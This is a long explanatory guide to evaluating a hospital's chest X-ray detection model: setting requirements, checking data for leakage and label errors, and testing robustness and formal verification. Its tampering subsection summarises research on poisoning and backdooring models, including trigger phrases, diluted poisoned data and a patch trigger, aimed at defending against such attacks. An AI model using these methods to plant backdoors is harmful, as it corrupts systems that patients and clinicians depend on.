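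Basing requirements on what is technically achievable is risky. A team that trains a prototype, measures a sensitivity of 0.87 and then sets the threshold at 0.85 has based the requirement on its model's performance rather than on the harms that errors could cause. If preventing those harms requires a sensitivity of 0.90 and the best available model reaches 0.87, the hospital group can narrow the application domain, pay for better data or abandon the project.

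Technical limits are also a reason not to demand as much robustness as possible. Deutsche Telekom warns that making a model far more robust than its use requires takes more effort and tends to worsen its performance, so it recommends only a small margin above the requirement. In most projects, then, the team should set the threshold based on the consequences of errors and check it against present performance. It should decide whether to go ahead with the project based on what is achievable.

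### What to settle for each property

For security, the group needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack the system, what they want and what they can access. Deutsche Telekom's questions include whether the model is public and whether attackers can see which input leads to which output. Either would make it easier to develop adversarial examples. The X-ray model isn't public, but a provider that sells it to many hospitals has to allow for the possibility that an attacker will obtain a copy.

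The main safety decision is the choice of fallback. If the model stops working or receives an image from outside its domain, the radiologists return to their usual reading order. This is a good fallback because it does not depend on the model, but it is safe only as long as the hospital has enough radiologists to work that way. If managers cut the night shift because the model seems to be doing well, they also weaken the fallback.

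A fairness requirement must specify which groups to compare and which measure to use, since common measures can conflict. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 paper by Loftus, Russell and colleagues, explains one such conflict. Equalised odds requires the same error rates in every group, while calibration requires a given prediction to be equally likely to be right in every group. A model can satisfy both only in special cases, such as when it predicts perfectly or when the outcome it predicts is equally common in every group.

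Suppose that 2% of the images in one group and 10% in another show a collapsed lung, and that the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% in both. A flag is then correct about 16% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second. For the hospital, equal sensitivity is probably the better measure, because a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. Relevant groups might include men and women, older and younger patients, and patients at each site.

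Setting privacy requirements starts with deciding which personal data the project needs. PANELFIT recommends that organisations weigh the accuracy they need against the amount of personal data it requires, and limit how long they keep data that identify people. The X-ray model needs the image and perhaps the scanner type. Testers also need each patient's age and sex to compare groups, but they do not need names. If the group decides this only after collecting the data, it may hold details it never needed or lack those needed for the fairness tests.

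Accountability requires naming the people responsible. The VDA calls for a project manager and suitable experts, and for contracts that specify who is liable for the system's behaviour. Deutsche Telekom also asks whether there is a contact person for wrong decisions, but gives this question a weight of only 2.8%, because such a person can limit the damage from a mistake but not prevent it. It is more useful to give each claim an owner, who makes sure that evidence for it exists and is senior enough to delay the release if it doesn't.

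### Requirements for the X-ray model

The hospital group and the provider could agree on these requirements:

| Harm | Claim | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with a collapsed lung waits too long | Sensitivity is above 0.90 across the application domain | Provider's head of development |
| The model misses too many patients X-rayed at the bedside | Sensitivity is above 0.85 on portable scanners | Provider's head of development |
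| False alarms delay other urgent patients | The model flags at most 10% of images without a collapsed lung, or 49 of 490 a day | Hospital's head of radiology |
| The model fails or receives an unsuitable image | The worklist returns to the usual reading order | Hospital's IT manager |

The threshold is lower for portable scanners because their images are poorer. This needs a written justification, since many of the patients scanned on them are among the sickest in the hospital. The model must also perform better on the fixed scanners to compensate. If cases are spread in proportion to images and the model reaches only 0.85 on portable scanners, it needs slightly more than 0.92 on the fixed ones to achieve 0.90 overall.

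A model that exactly met the overall limits would flag 58 images a day, of which only nine would show a collapsed lung. Radiologists should know this before they start using the model, or they may conclude that it is broken.

For the first two claims, the evaluation phase has to include a statistical test of whether the true value is above the threshold. A measured sensitivity of 0.91 on a few dozen cases does not show that the true sensitivity exceeds 0.90. If the group later has a good reason to change a threshold, it should record the reason and the date, and test the model against the new threshold on fresh data.

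## Checking the data in the data management phase

To find out whether the X-ray model's sensitivity is above 0.90, the hospital group needs reliably labelled X-rays that were not used to develop the model. The provider needs many more X-rays to train it. An assessor examines both sets before looking at any results, because flawed data can make a poor model look good, and further tests on the same data will not reveal the problem.

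For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the AI Act turns most of these checks into legal duties, which will apply from the same dates as Article 15. It covers the data for training, tuning and testing. Providers must:

- manage how they collect, label and clean the data, and know where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them
- state what the data are supposed to measure, and assess whether they have enough suitable data
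- look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them
- identify gaps in the data and decide how to deal with them
- use datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

The data must also suit the people and places the provider intends the system for. Like Article 15, the article sets no numbers. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that "representative" still has no exact definition for data as complex as images. They propose calling test data representative if it is drawn independently and at random from the described application domain.

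### Origin, rights and versions

The assessor starts with a list of every data source and the right to use each one. The VDA expects a company to own its data, license them or use data that are free for commercial purposes. It also expects a description of the collection and labelling procedures detailed enough for someone to repeat them. The hospital group could name the sites and dates, the search that selected the images from its archive, and the agreement that lets the provider train a commercial model on them. "We downloaded a public dataset" is a bad answer even if the licence allows the use, because whoever compiled it may have copied images from elsewhere.

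In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, an audit of public brain scans for tumour detection, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that two collections often used as if they were independent overlap: 82.9% of the smaller one is also in the larger one. A team that trained on the larger collection and tested on the smaller would believe it had tested its model on new patients. The larger collection's documentation lists the smaller one as a source, so teams could have discovered the overlap by reading it.

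For versioning, the VDA wants raw data stored unchanged, with a history of every change to the dataset. A common method is to give each file a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if even one pixel is altered. A version of the dataset is then a list of fingerprints, with the label, scanner, date and patient code for each image, and the record of each trained model identifies the list it used. The assessor can check this by asking the team to rebuild the training set of an earlier model and compare the fingerprints. A team without these records can't do that, and if it later discovers 400 wrong labels, it can't tell which models were trained on them.

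The VDA allows companies to simulate data for rare cases, such as defective parts, if experts document the reason and how the simulated data differ from real data. The system under development must not generate its own training or test data.

### Coverage of the application domain

A useful description of the data includes a table with the number of images with and without a collapsed lung for each scanner type, site, age group and sex, next to the shares expected in use. An assessor learns little from a total such as "200,000 images". Empty or nearly empty cells in the table are the gaps that Article 10 requires providers to identify.

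Suppose that the hospital group wants 300 test images that show a collapsed lung. At a prevalence of 2%, it needs about

300 / 0.02 = 15,000 X-rays

which is 30 days of traffic at 500 a day. If collapsed lungs are equally common on both kinds of scanner, about 90 of the 300 will come from portable scanners and 210 from fixed ones. By chance alone, the total could easily be 270 or 330, so the group should plan a few spare days. Ninety cases are not many for a separate claim about portable scanners, so the group may need the extra portable images that its sampling strategy allows.

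The group should pick its random days from the whole past year, because thirty days in a row would cover only one season and might fall when one site's scanner was out of service.

Schweighofer and colleagues have seen developers use filters to make ordinary images look as if they came from other operating conditions, instead of collecting images under those conditions. As a result, the model was never trained or tested on data from the real conditions. The provider of the X-ray model could make the same mistake by blurring images from fixed scanners and labelling them as portable X-rays. Portable X-rays also differ in the patient's position and in the tubes and cables around the bed, which a blur filter does not reproduce.

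Treatment can also distort coverage. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so an archive contains many X-rays of patients who already have a drain. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) developed *CheXNet*, a model for reading chest X-rays, and their example of a detected collapsed lung shows a patient with a drain. A model might learn to recognise the drain, which would be useless for undiagnosed patients. The hospital group should therefore count the positive images without a drain and report the sensitivity on them separately.

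### Label quality

The assessor needs to know who labelled the images, with what instructions, how often the labellers agreed and who settled disagreements. The hospital group could have two radiologists label each test image independently and a third decide where they differ, all following a written rule for very small collapses. Labels taken straight from old reports would be a bad sign if nobody had checked a sample.

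Even experts disagree a lot on some findings. Rajpurkar and colleagues had four radiologists label 420 chest X-rays for pneumonia, then scored each radiologist against the labels from the other three and from their model. The score, F1, combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right. Perfect agreement would give 1, but the radiologists averaged 0.387. A collapsed lung is probably easier to agree on, but the group should still measure agreement.

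Label errors are common in well-known test sets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten of them. A program picked out examples where trained models confidently predicted a different label, and human reviewers checked these. The paper estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Tests for language models also contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) checked questions from a popular multiple-choice test by hand and estimated that 6.49% contained an error. Among the virology questions examined, the figure was 57%.

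When true cases are rare, even a small share of wrong labels can ruin a measurement. Suppose that all 300 images of collapsed lungs are labelled correctly, but 1% of the other 14,700 images are wrongly labelled positive. The test set then contains 447 images labelled positive, of which 147 are false. A model that finds 92% of the real cases and flags 10% of the other images would flag about 276 of the 300 and 15 of the 147. Its measured sensitivity would be 291/447, or 65%, and the group would reject a model that met its requirement. A second radiologist can prevent this by rereading only the 447 images labelled positive.

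Collapses that the labellers overlooked are harder to correct, because there may be only a few of them among more than 14,000 images labelled negative. They can also inflate the model's measured performance if the labellers and the model tend to miss the same small collapses. The group should reread the images where the model's output differs from the label, since errors are most likely there, and also a random sample of the rest. If it reread only the first set, every correction would change a label to match the model's output and so raise the measured performance.

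### Keeping training and test data apart

Data leakage inflates test results, and its main types call for different checks:

| Type | How it could affect the X-rays | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | The same X-ray is in both sets, perhaps resized | Compare fingerprints, then the images themselves |
| Target | An image contains a sign that someone has already made the diagnosis | Check what exists at the moment of use, and train a model on the suspicious feature alone |
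| Group | Different X-rays of one patient are in both sets | Look for patient codes that occur in both |
| Time | The training set includes X-rays taken after those in the test set | Compare the dates |
| Preprocessing | The team adjusts, selects or copies images before splitting them | Read the code and confirm that the split comes first |

Fingerprints find identical files, but a resized or recompressed copy has a different fingerprint. Vangala and colleagues therefore shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels and calculated the correlation between each test image and each training image:

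ρ = (x − x̄) · (y − ȳ) / (‖x − x̄‖ ‖y − ȳ‖)

Here x and y are the lists of pixel values in the two images, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result is 1 if the images differ only in overall brightness and contrast. Counting pairs at 0.98 or above as duplicates, they found that 28.8% of the test images in the larger brain-scan collection had a near-copy in its training set. Raising the threshold to 0.995 reduced the count only from 460 to 432, so most were real copies rather than similar scans.

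A common alternative, the perceptual hash, gives similar images similar codes. In the same study, it flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates in a collection of chest X-rays that contained none. Chest X-rays look very similar, so the hospital group should first test its duplicate detector on images it knows to be different.

Spotting target leakage takes some knowledge of the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included the use of blood pressure drugs. A file's source can also leak the target. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a bird call classifier trained on recordings of different species that come from different sources and have different audio formats. The model could learn to recognise the format and fail once all recordings use the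 same format.

Vangala and colleagues tested for this by training a simple model on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished scans with a tumour from those without at a balanced accuracy of 0.959, where guessing would give 0.5. An image classifier sees only the pixels, but it can pick up traces of the source in them. The test takes minutes, and a high score suggests that the source and the label are linked. The hospital group's data could have this problem if most of its images of collapsed lungs came from one site.

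The best-known case of group leakage concerns the first version of CheXNet. Its developers used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, or between three and four images per patient. They assigned 80% of the images at random to training and 20% to validation, and many patients ended up on both sides. For a patient with four images, one of them in the validation set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is

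1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

According to Schweighofer and colleagues, CheXNet memorised features of individual patients and used them to predict disease. A model can do this by, for example, associating the shape of someone's ribs with that person's earlier label. Later versions of CheXNet kept all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set.

The hospital group needs the same rule, because doctors often repeat the X-ray of a collapsed lung to see whether it has re-expanded. If a patient appears in the 15,000 test images, all of that patient's other images must stay out of the training set. The group should also report how many patients the 300 positive images come from. If there are only 150, the images provide less independent evidence than 300 images from different patients would.

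Training and test data can overlap by institution as well as by patient. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines tests for models that analyse microscope images of tissue, and reports that the training and test data often came from the same institutions, even where developers had removed shared cases. Whether this overlap is a problem depends on what the provider claims about the model. The X-ray model will be used at the hospital group's own sites, so both sets may include data from those sites. A provider that wants to claim good performance at new hospitals, however, has to keep all data from at least one hospital out of training.

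To avoid time leakage, the group can train on earlier years and draw its 30 test days from the latest one. Preprocessing leakage mostly comes from doing steps in the wrong order. If a team copies rare positive images before splitting the data, copies of the same image can end up in both the training and test sets. Developers should also calculate any adjustments, such as the average brightness they subtract, from training images alone.

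Leakage can also happen through model selection, even if the files contain no mistakes. A team that tries 20 models on the test set and reports the best result has used the test set to choose the model. Schweighofer and colleagues say that developers should not even be able to inspect test data. The simplest way to ensure this is for the hospital to keep the test set and run the final test itself.

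### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews of machine learning in science that together found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024. Two radiology reviews on the list found leakage or related flaws in 16 of 62 papers and in 39 of 50. These figures do not give an overall rate, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. Most of those reviews also checked only the published papers, not the code or data, so they probably missed some cases.

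Other reviews disagree about how careful researchers have become about leakage. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 brain imaging studies as having a low risk of leakage, based on what the studies reported. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed splitting their data by patient. It recommends treating an unstated splitting method as a red flag, which is a sensible rule for assessors too.

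The effect of leakage on results varies widely by type. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared the same analyses with and without each type of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets. It measured the change in AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Scaling the data before splitting them, a standard textbook example of leakage, changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. Choosing among models by their test results raised it by 0.040 on average. Duplicates raised it by more than 0.07 in extreme cases, mostly for models that can memorise individual examples. An assessor with little time should therefore look for duplicates and reused test sets before checking the scaling. The study did not test images, so the ranking might be different for X-rays.

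In medical images, group leakage sometimes has a clear effect and sometimes almost none. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes a study of lung scans from 110 patients in which accuracy was 81.3% to 83.1% when researchers split the data by patient, and higher when they split it by slice. CheXNet's AUC for collapsed lungs fell only from 0.8932 in the first version to 0.8887 in the later version, which split the data by patient. Even that drop may have other causes, since the later version also trained on a smaller share of the images.

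Vangala and colleagues likewise found that removing every near-copy from the test set changed balanced accuracy by less than 0.01 on average. But 95.5% of the test images that they could trace to a patient still came from patients who also appeared in the training set, and the link between source and label remained. A stable score after removing duplicates shows only that the duplicates weren't raising it, so the group still has to check for the other types of leakage directly.

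### Tampering

Data poisoning can give a model a backdoor, a fault that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. Assessors cannot rely on existing schemes to cover data poisoning. In 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues still listed it as future work for TÜV Austria's catalogue.

A large training set does not necessarily protect a language model from poisoning, although it seemed safer when people thought of poisoning in percentages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce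 gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that this pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviour more complex than producing gibberish.

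Inspecting a random sample is a weak defence against data poisoning. If 250 of a million training items are poisoned and a reviewer inspects 1,000 at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned item is 1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1,000, or about 22%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

Checking every item in the training data may not be enough to rule out poisoning. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning: Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. They instructed a language model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the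 researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written in reply to other requests, the trained model gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the task of continuing a list, so the model cannot tell which of the two goes with German, and it favours the task. The clean lists contain the task without the name or any influence from German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1:

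L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) raises it to 0.76.

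A small image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers took 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, added a white patch in one corner and labelled them all "7". They then tested the patch on other digits, which they had never poisoned. The classifier labelled 9.8% of these "7" at first, and 60.5% after training with 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 as well. Even without the clean data, the patch almost always made the classifier label a digit from 0 to 4 as "7", so a tester who tried it only on other digits would have badly underestimated the danger.

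These experiments used small models and constructed data, so nobody knows how easily the effect would occur in a hospital's X-ray model. They still reveal a gap in screening data item by item, which catches crude attacks and honest mistakes, but no filter could have found German in a list of numbers. Training a model on a suspicious batch alone could also wrongly clear that batch, so the test has to use a model trained on the whole mixture.

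The hospital group's best protection is probably to control who can add or relabel images and to log every change. The assessor can also ask for a comparison between sources. If X-rays from one source all have the same mark in a corner and an unusual share of positive labels, the mark could act as a trigger, whether or not anyone intended it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before mixing data, although they have not tested this. A virus scan would be poor evidence that the data is safe, because a poisoned X-ray is a normal file.

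### Personal data

X-rays are health data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits their use unless an exception applies. The hospital group needs such an exception as well as a legal basis, and it may use only the data necessary for its purpose. The assessor should see the exception and the legal basis in writing, together with a record of who can access the images, where the provider processes them and when it will delete them. Schweighofer and colleagues also require an assessment of the effects on people's rights whenever a system processes personal data.

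The group should remove names and dates of birth, even where they are printed on the image. But it should replace the patient number with a code instead of deleting it, because it needs an identifier to split the data by patient. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses a public archive of 1,224 microscope images from 230 patients. The archive has no patient identifiers, so a split by patient is impossible.

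Images with a patient code are still personal data for anyone who could reasonably trace the code back to the patient, so removing the names alone does not exempt them from data protection law. Checking whether someone could extract patient data from the trained model requires separate tests.

Privacy can also conflict with versioning. The VDA wants raw data in storage that nobody can alter, but it also wants companies to respect people's right to have their data erased. The group could resolve this by deleting the image and recording in the version list when and why it did so. It could no longer rebuild the old dataset exactly, but an assessor could see what was missing.

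Comparing groups may require especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as artificial or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must also limit access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

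### Data added for retraining

If the provider retrains the model on new X-rays, for example because incoming images have changed, each new batch needs the same checks as the original data. Retraining also creates new risks.

A patient in the test set may come back for another X-ray a year later. If that image goes into the new training batch, the patient is in both the training and test sets, even though the original split was correct. The group should keep a permanent list of test patients and check every batch against it.

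The model may also influence its own future labels. A radiologist who sees a flag looks more carefully and may find a small collapse they would otherwise have missed, while a similar case without a flag stays labelled as normal. A model trained on these labels would learn to miss the same cases. Under Article 10, providers must pay particular attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The group could record whether the radiologist had seen the flag and have someone label a random sample of new images without seeing the model's flags.

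The results of Clarke and colleagues also mean that approving each batch separately is not enough, because an entirely clean new batch can still strengthen the effect of poisoned images that have been in the training set for years. After each retraining, the provider should repeat its backdoor tests on the new model, and keep the previous model and its data version in case it has to revert to them.

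## Measuring robustness in the evaluation phase

The hospital group now has about 15,000 test X-rays, 300 of which show a collapsed lung, and a list of claims to test. AESIA recommends six steps for assessing robustness:

1. Set the requirements and choose metrics for them.
2. Plan experiments that can show whether the system meets the requirements.
3. Run the experiments and record the datasets, outputs and results.
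4. Analyse the results using the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret them together, including how they have changed over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and if not, return to the step that needs correcting.

These steps closely follow a workflow in ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the overview that opens the 24029 series on neural networks. The workflow's planning stage produces a written protocol containing the test design, the reasons for the tests and the proposed analysis. If the protocol is dated before the first test, an auditor can check that nobody chose the analysis after seeing the results.

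AESIA's example is a system that detects false complaints. Its worst mistake would be to classify a true complaint as false, because nobody would then deal with the complaint properly. Testers select equal numbers of true and false complaints and make new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a broad list of Spanish words. They then compare the system's outputs for the new versions with those for the originals.

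This test takes little work because testers only compare outputs and don't have to label the new versions. But a random change can alter the meaning. If "stole" becomes "lent", the text may no longer describe a crime, so a different output would not be a mistake. Someone should therefore read a sample of the new versions to check how many keep the original meaning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft third part of the series, gives examples of safer changes, such as swapping neighbouring letters or adding a random web address to a social media post. The provider also has to decide in advance how many outputs may change, which AESIA's example does not specify.

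AESIA recommends repeating the cycle until the system reaches its goal. Developers can repeat it as often as they like while improving the model, but the final test needs data they did not use in any earlier round.

### Whether the test data can support a conclusion

The checks for leakage in the data phase establish that the test images are independent of the training images. The test images should also be independent of each other, which they are not if several come from the same patient. A common approximation for the effective number of images is

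n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of images, m is the number per patient, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. If the 300 positive images came from 150 patients with two images each, and ρ were 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence as 200 independent images.

The images also have to come from the application domain. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that different people will interpret a written domain description slightly differently. They propose interpreting it as an average informed user would, a standard similar to one in product liability law. The hospital group could apply this by having someone outside the development team select the sample using only the written description.

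Testing the effect of a change requires data with and without it. ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes between matched pairs and separate datasets. If a matched pair consists of the same X-ray with and without added noise, only the noise can explain a different result. Images from fixed and portable scanners form separate datasets, which also differ in the patients and their positions. Comparing them shows how well the model works on portable images, but can't isolate the effect of the scanner.

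How many images are enough depends on the claim and on the method for testing it.

### Choosing a method

The ISO/IEC 24029 series groups methods for assessing robustness into three types. Statistical methods measure performance on specified data, so that others can repeat the measurement. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, and include trials in real use.

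The choice of method often depends on how the claim is worded. "The model flags more than 90% of collapsed lungs" requires a statistical test. "The pump never exceeds the maximum dose for any valid sensor reading" requires a proof. "Radiologists can work with the alerts during a busy night shift" requires a trial in the hospital. The ISO/IEC overview describes combining the methods as normal practice, because each covers only part of robustness.

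An assessor should check what a provider means by "formal". In another of AESIA's examples, a provider builds a function that correctly classifies a control group of complaints from their word frequencies, then compares the AI system's predictions with the function's. AESIA calls this an incomplete formal method. The comparison may be a useful cross-check, but it does not prove anything about untested complaints.

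### Testing against a threshold

A model that gets 94% of its test cases right may still have a true accuracy below 90%, because it may have been lucky with the sample. The binomial test measures how much luck that would take. It starts by assuming that the true accuracy is exactly at the threshold, then calculates the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed. With 94 correct answers out of 100 and a threshold of 90%, this probability, the p-value, is

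Σ C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100 − k) = 0.117, for k from 94 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 100. By convention, the model passes if the p-value is below 0.05, so here it fails. In the same example from Schweighofer and colleagues, 188 correct answers out of 200 are also 94%, but the p-value falls to 0.032 and the model passes.

A p-value of 0.117 does not mean that the model has an 11.7% chance of being inadequate. Nor does failing the test show that the model is below the threshold. It shows only that the evidence is too weak to rule this out. Small samples often fail good models, as one can see by calculating the chance that a model with a true accuracy of 94% passes:

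| Test cases | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 28% |
| 200 | 188 | 58% |
| 300 | 279 | 80% |

A provider should do this calculation before collecting data. If it believes its model is only slightly better than the threshold, it needs a much larger sample, or it will probably fail.

Some robustness scores are unsuitable for setting a threshold. ISO/IEC's draft describes methods that estimate the smallest change that could alter a model's decision, or how sharply its output curves. It recommends using these methods to compare models, not to judge one model in isolation.

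### Rare failures

For rare failures, testers often want to know what they can conclude if they see none at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To support a claim that the rate is below p at 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need at least 299 independent trials without a failure. For 0.1%, they need at least 2,995. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation. If one failure occurs, the 1% claim requires at least 473 trials with no further failures. Testers have to fix the number of trials in advance, since otherwise they could keep testing until the results supported the claim.

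The trials must also be drawn at random from the conditions the claim covers. If a tester makes 299 noisy versions of one X-ray and the model handles all of them, the result supports a low failure rate for that X-ray under that noise, but it provides almost no evidence about other patients.

Showing a failure rate below one in a million this way would take about three million trials. ISO/IEC's draft mentions multilevel splitting, which can need far fewer. Testers find inputs that bring the model closer to failure, then sample near those to find inputs that bring it closer still. If one in ten samples at each level reaches the next, and failure is six levels away, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. This takes perhaps a few thousand samples per level. The estimate may be too low if the search misses an isolated group of failures, so it is weaker evidence than a proof.

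### What a proof guarantees

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem of formal verification as

for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

where f is the network, X is a region of inputs and ψ is the property that the output must have. For an image classifier, X is usually every image within a small distance of a given one, and ψ says that the label stays correct. A proof then covers every image in the region, including those that no tester would have tried. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of the series, the analysis can also end with a counterexample or without a conclusion.

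Many tools calculate limits on a network's output. A small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows why the result can be inconclusive. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each take any value from −1 to 1. One layer of the network calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next calculates z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest method tracks only the range of each number. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so this method gives z a range of −4 to 4. But x₂ cancels out, so z = 2x₁ and actually lies between −2 and 2. The simple method therefore cannot prove that z stays below 3, but a method that also tracks how y₁ and y₂ depend on the inputs can.

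Both methods calculate a range that always contains the true one, so they cannot prove a false property, but they may fail to prove a true one. If the result is inconclusive, a tool can divide the region into smaller parts and calculate the limits for each. With enough time this gives a definite answer, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, verification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

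An annual competition gives an idea of the size of network that researchers attempt to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its test problems:

- The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to small changes across the whole image.
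- Two other image classifiers have 2.5 and 3.8 million weights.
- Two vision transformers, a newer type of image model, have only about 70,000 weights each. Their designers made them small so that tools could cope, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.
- The text classifiers have about 4,000 weights. They work on numbers that a larger language model produces from each sentence, and the proof does not cover that larger model.

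Tools have attempted proofs for networks of these sizes, but they may run out of time on any of them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for the larger of two classifiers from the 2024 competition that sort small photographs into 100 classes. They divided the network's weights between two graphics cards because memory often limits these tools. Proofs about tiny changes to individual images are therefore sometimes possible for an ordinary image model with a few million weights, but proofs about a whole large language model are far out of reach.

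Formal methods work best for small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. One long-standing competition problem uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. An engineer can specify a region such as "the other aircraft is far away and slower", and a proof for that region covers every such situation. By contrast, nobody can describe "all portable X-rays of adults" as a range of pixel values.

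Researchers can extend robustness proofs to more realistic changes by attaching a second network that generates those changes. In one competition problem, the generator slants handwritten digits, and the task is to prove that a classifier still classifies them correctly. Such a proof covers only the distortions the generator can produce, so an assessor also needs evidence that they resemble real distortions.

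The verification tools may have bugs too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its problems contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly claim a proof. Rounding can also cause errors, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the computer rounds its calculations. An assessor should therefore ask which arithmetic the proof assumes, and run any counterexample on the version of the model that will be deployed.

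### Corruptions, shifted data and worst-case search

When robustness can't be proved, testers can change the inputs and observe how the system responds. These experiments are often classed as empirical, but under ISO/IEC's draft they are statistical when testers measure the results on a fixed dataset. Whether someone else could repeat the test matters more than how it is classified.

A corruption test applies a specific disturbance, such as noise or blur, at increasing strengths. The disturbance should be realistic, such as power line noise in a heart recording. ISO/IEC's draft requires testers to examine each disturbance separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, since a model may handle blur and low contrast separately but not together.

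Testers usually report the drop in performance, but this can hide a lot of instability. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 clean photographs and 890 of the blurred versions. The blur may have caused 10 new mistakes, or it may have caused 60 and corrected 50 others. In the second case, the classifier's answers for many photographs depend on slight differences in focus. Testers should therefore report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, which they can do only by comparing the results for the clean and altered versions of each input.

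Corruptions are artificial, so testers should also use real data from other settings. Ladner and colleagues report that a network for recognising traffic signs was 96.5% accurate on German signs, 88.2% on Belgian ones and 81.5% on Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed types of sign that did not occur in the German data. Testers could not have predicted these figures by adding noise to German photographs.

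Worst-case search looks for the most harmful change within a limit. Schweighofer and colleagues write it as

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

where x is the input, y is its correct label and δ is the change. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is, and ε limits the size of the change, for example to 8 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale for any pixel. If testers have access to the model's weights, they can calculate which direction of change for each pixel increases the loss, take a small step in that direction and repeat.

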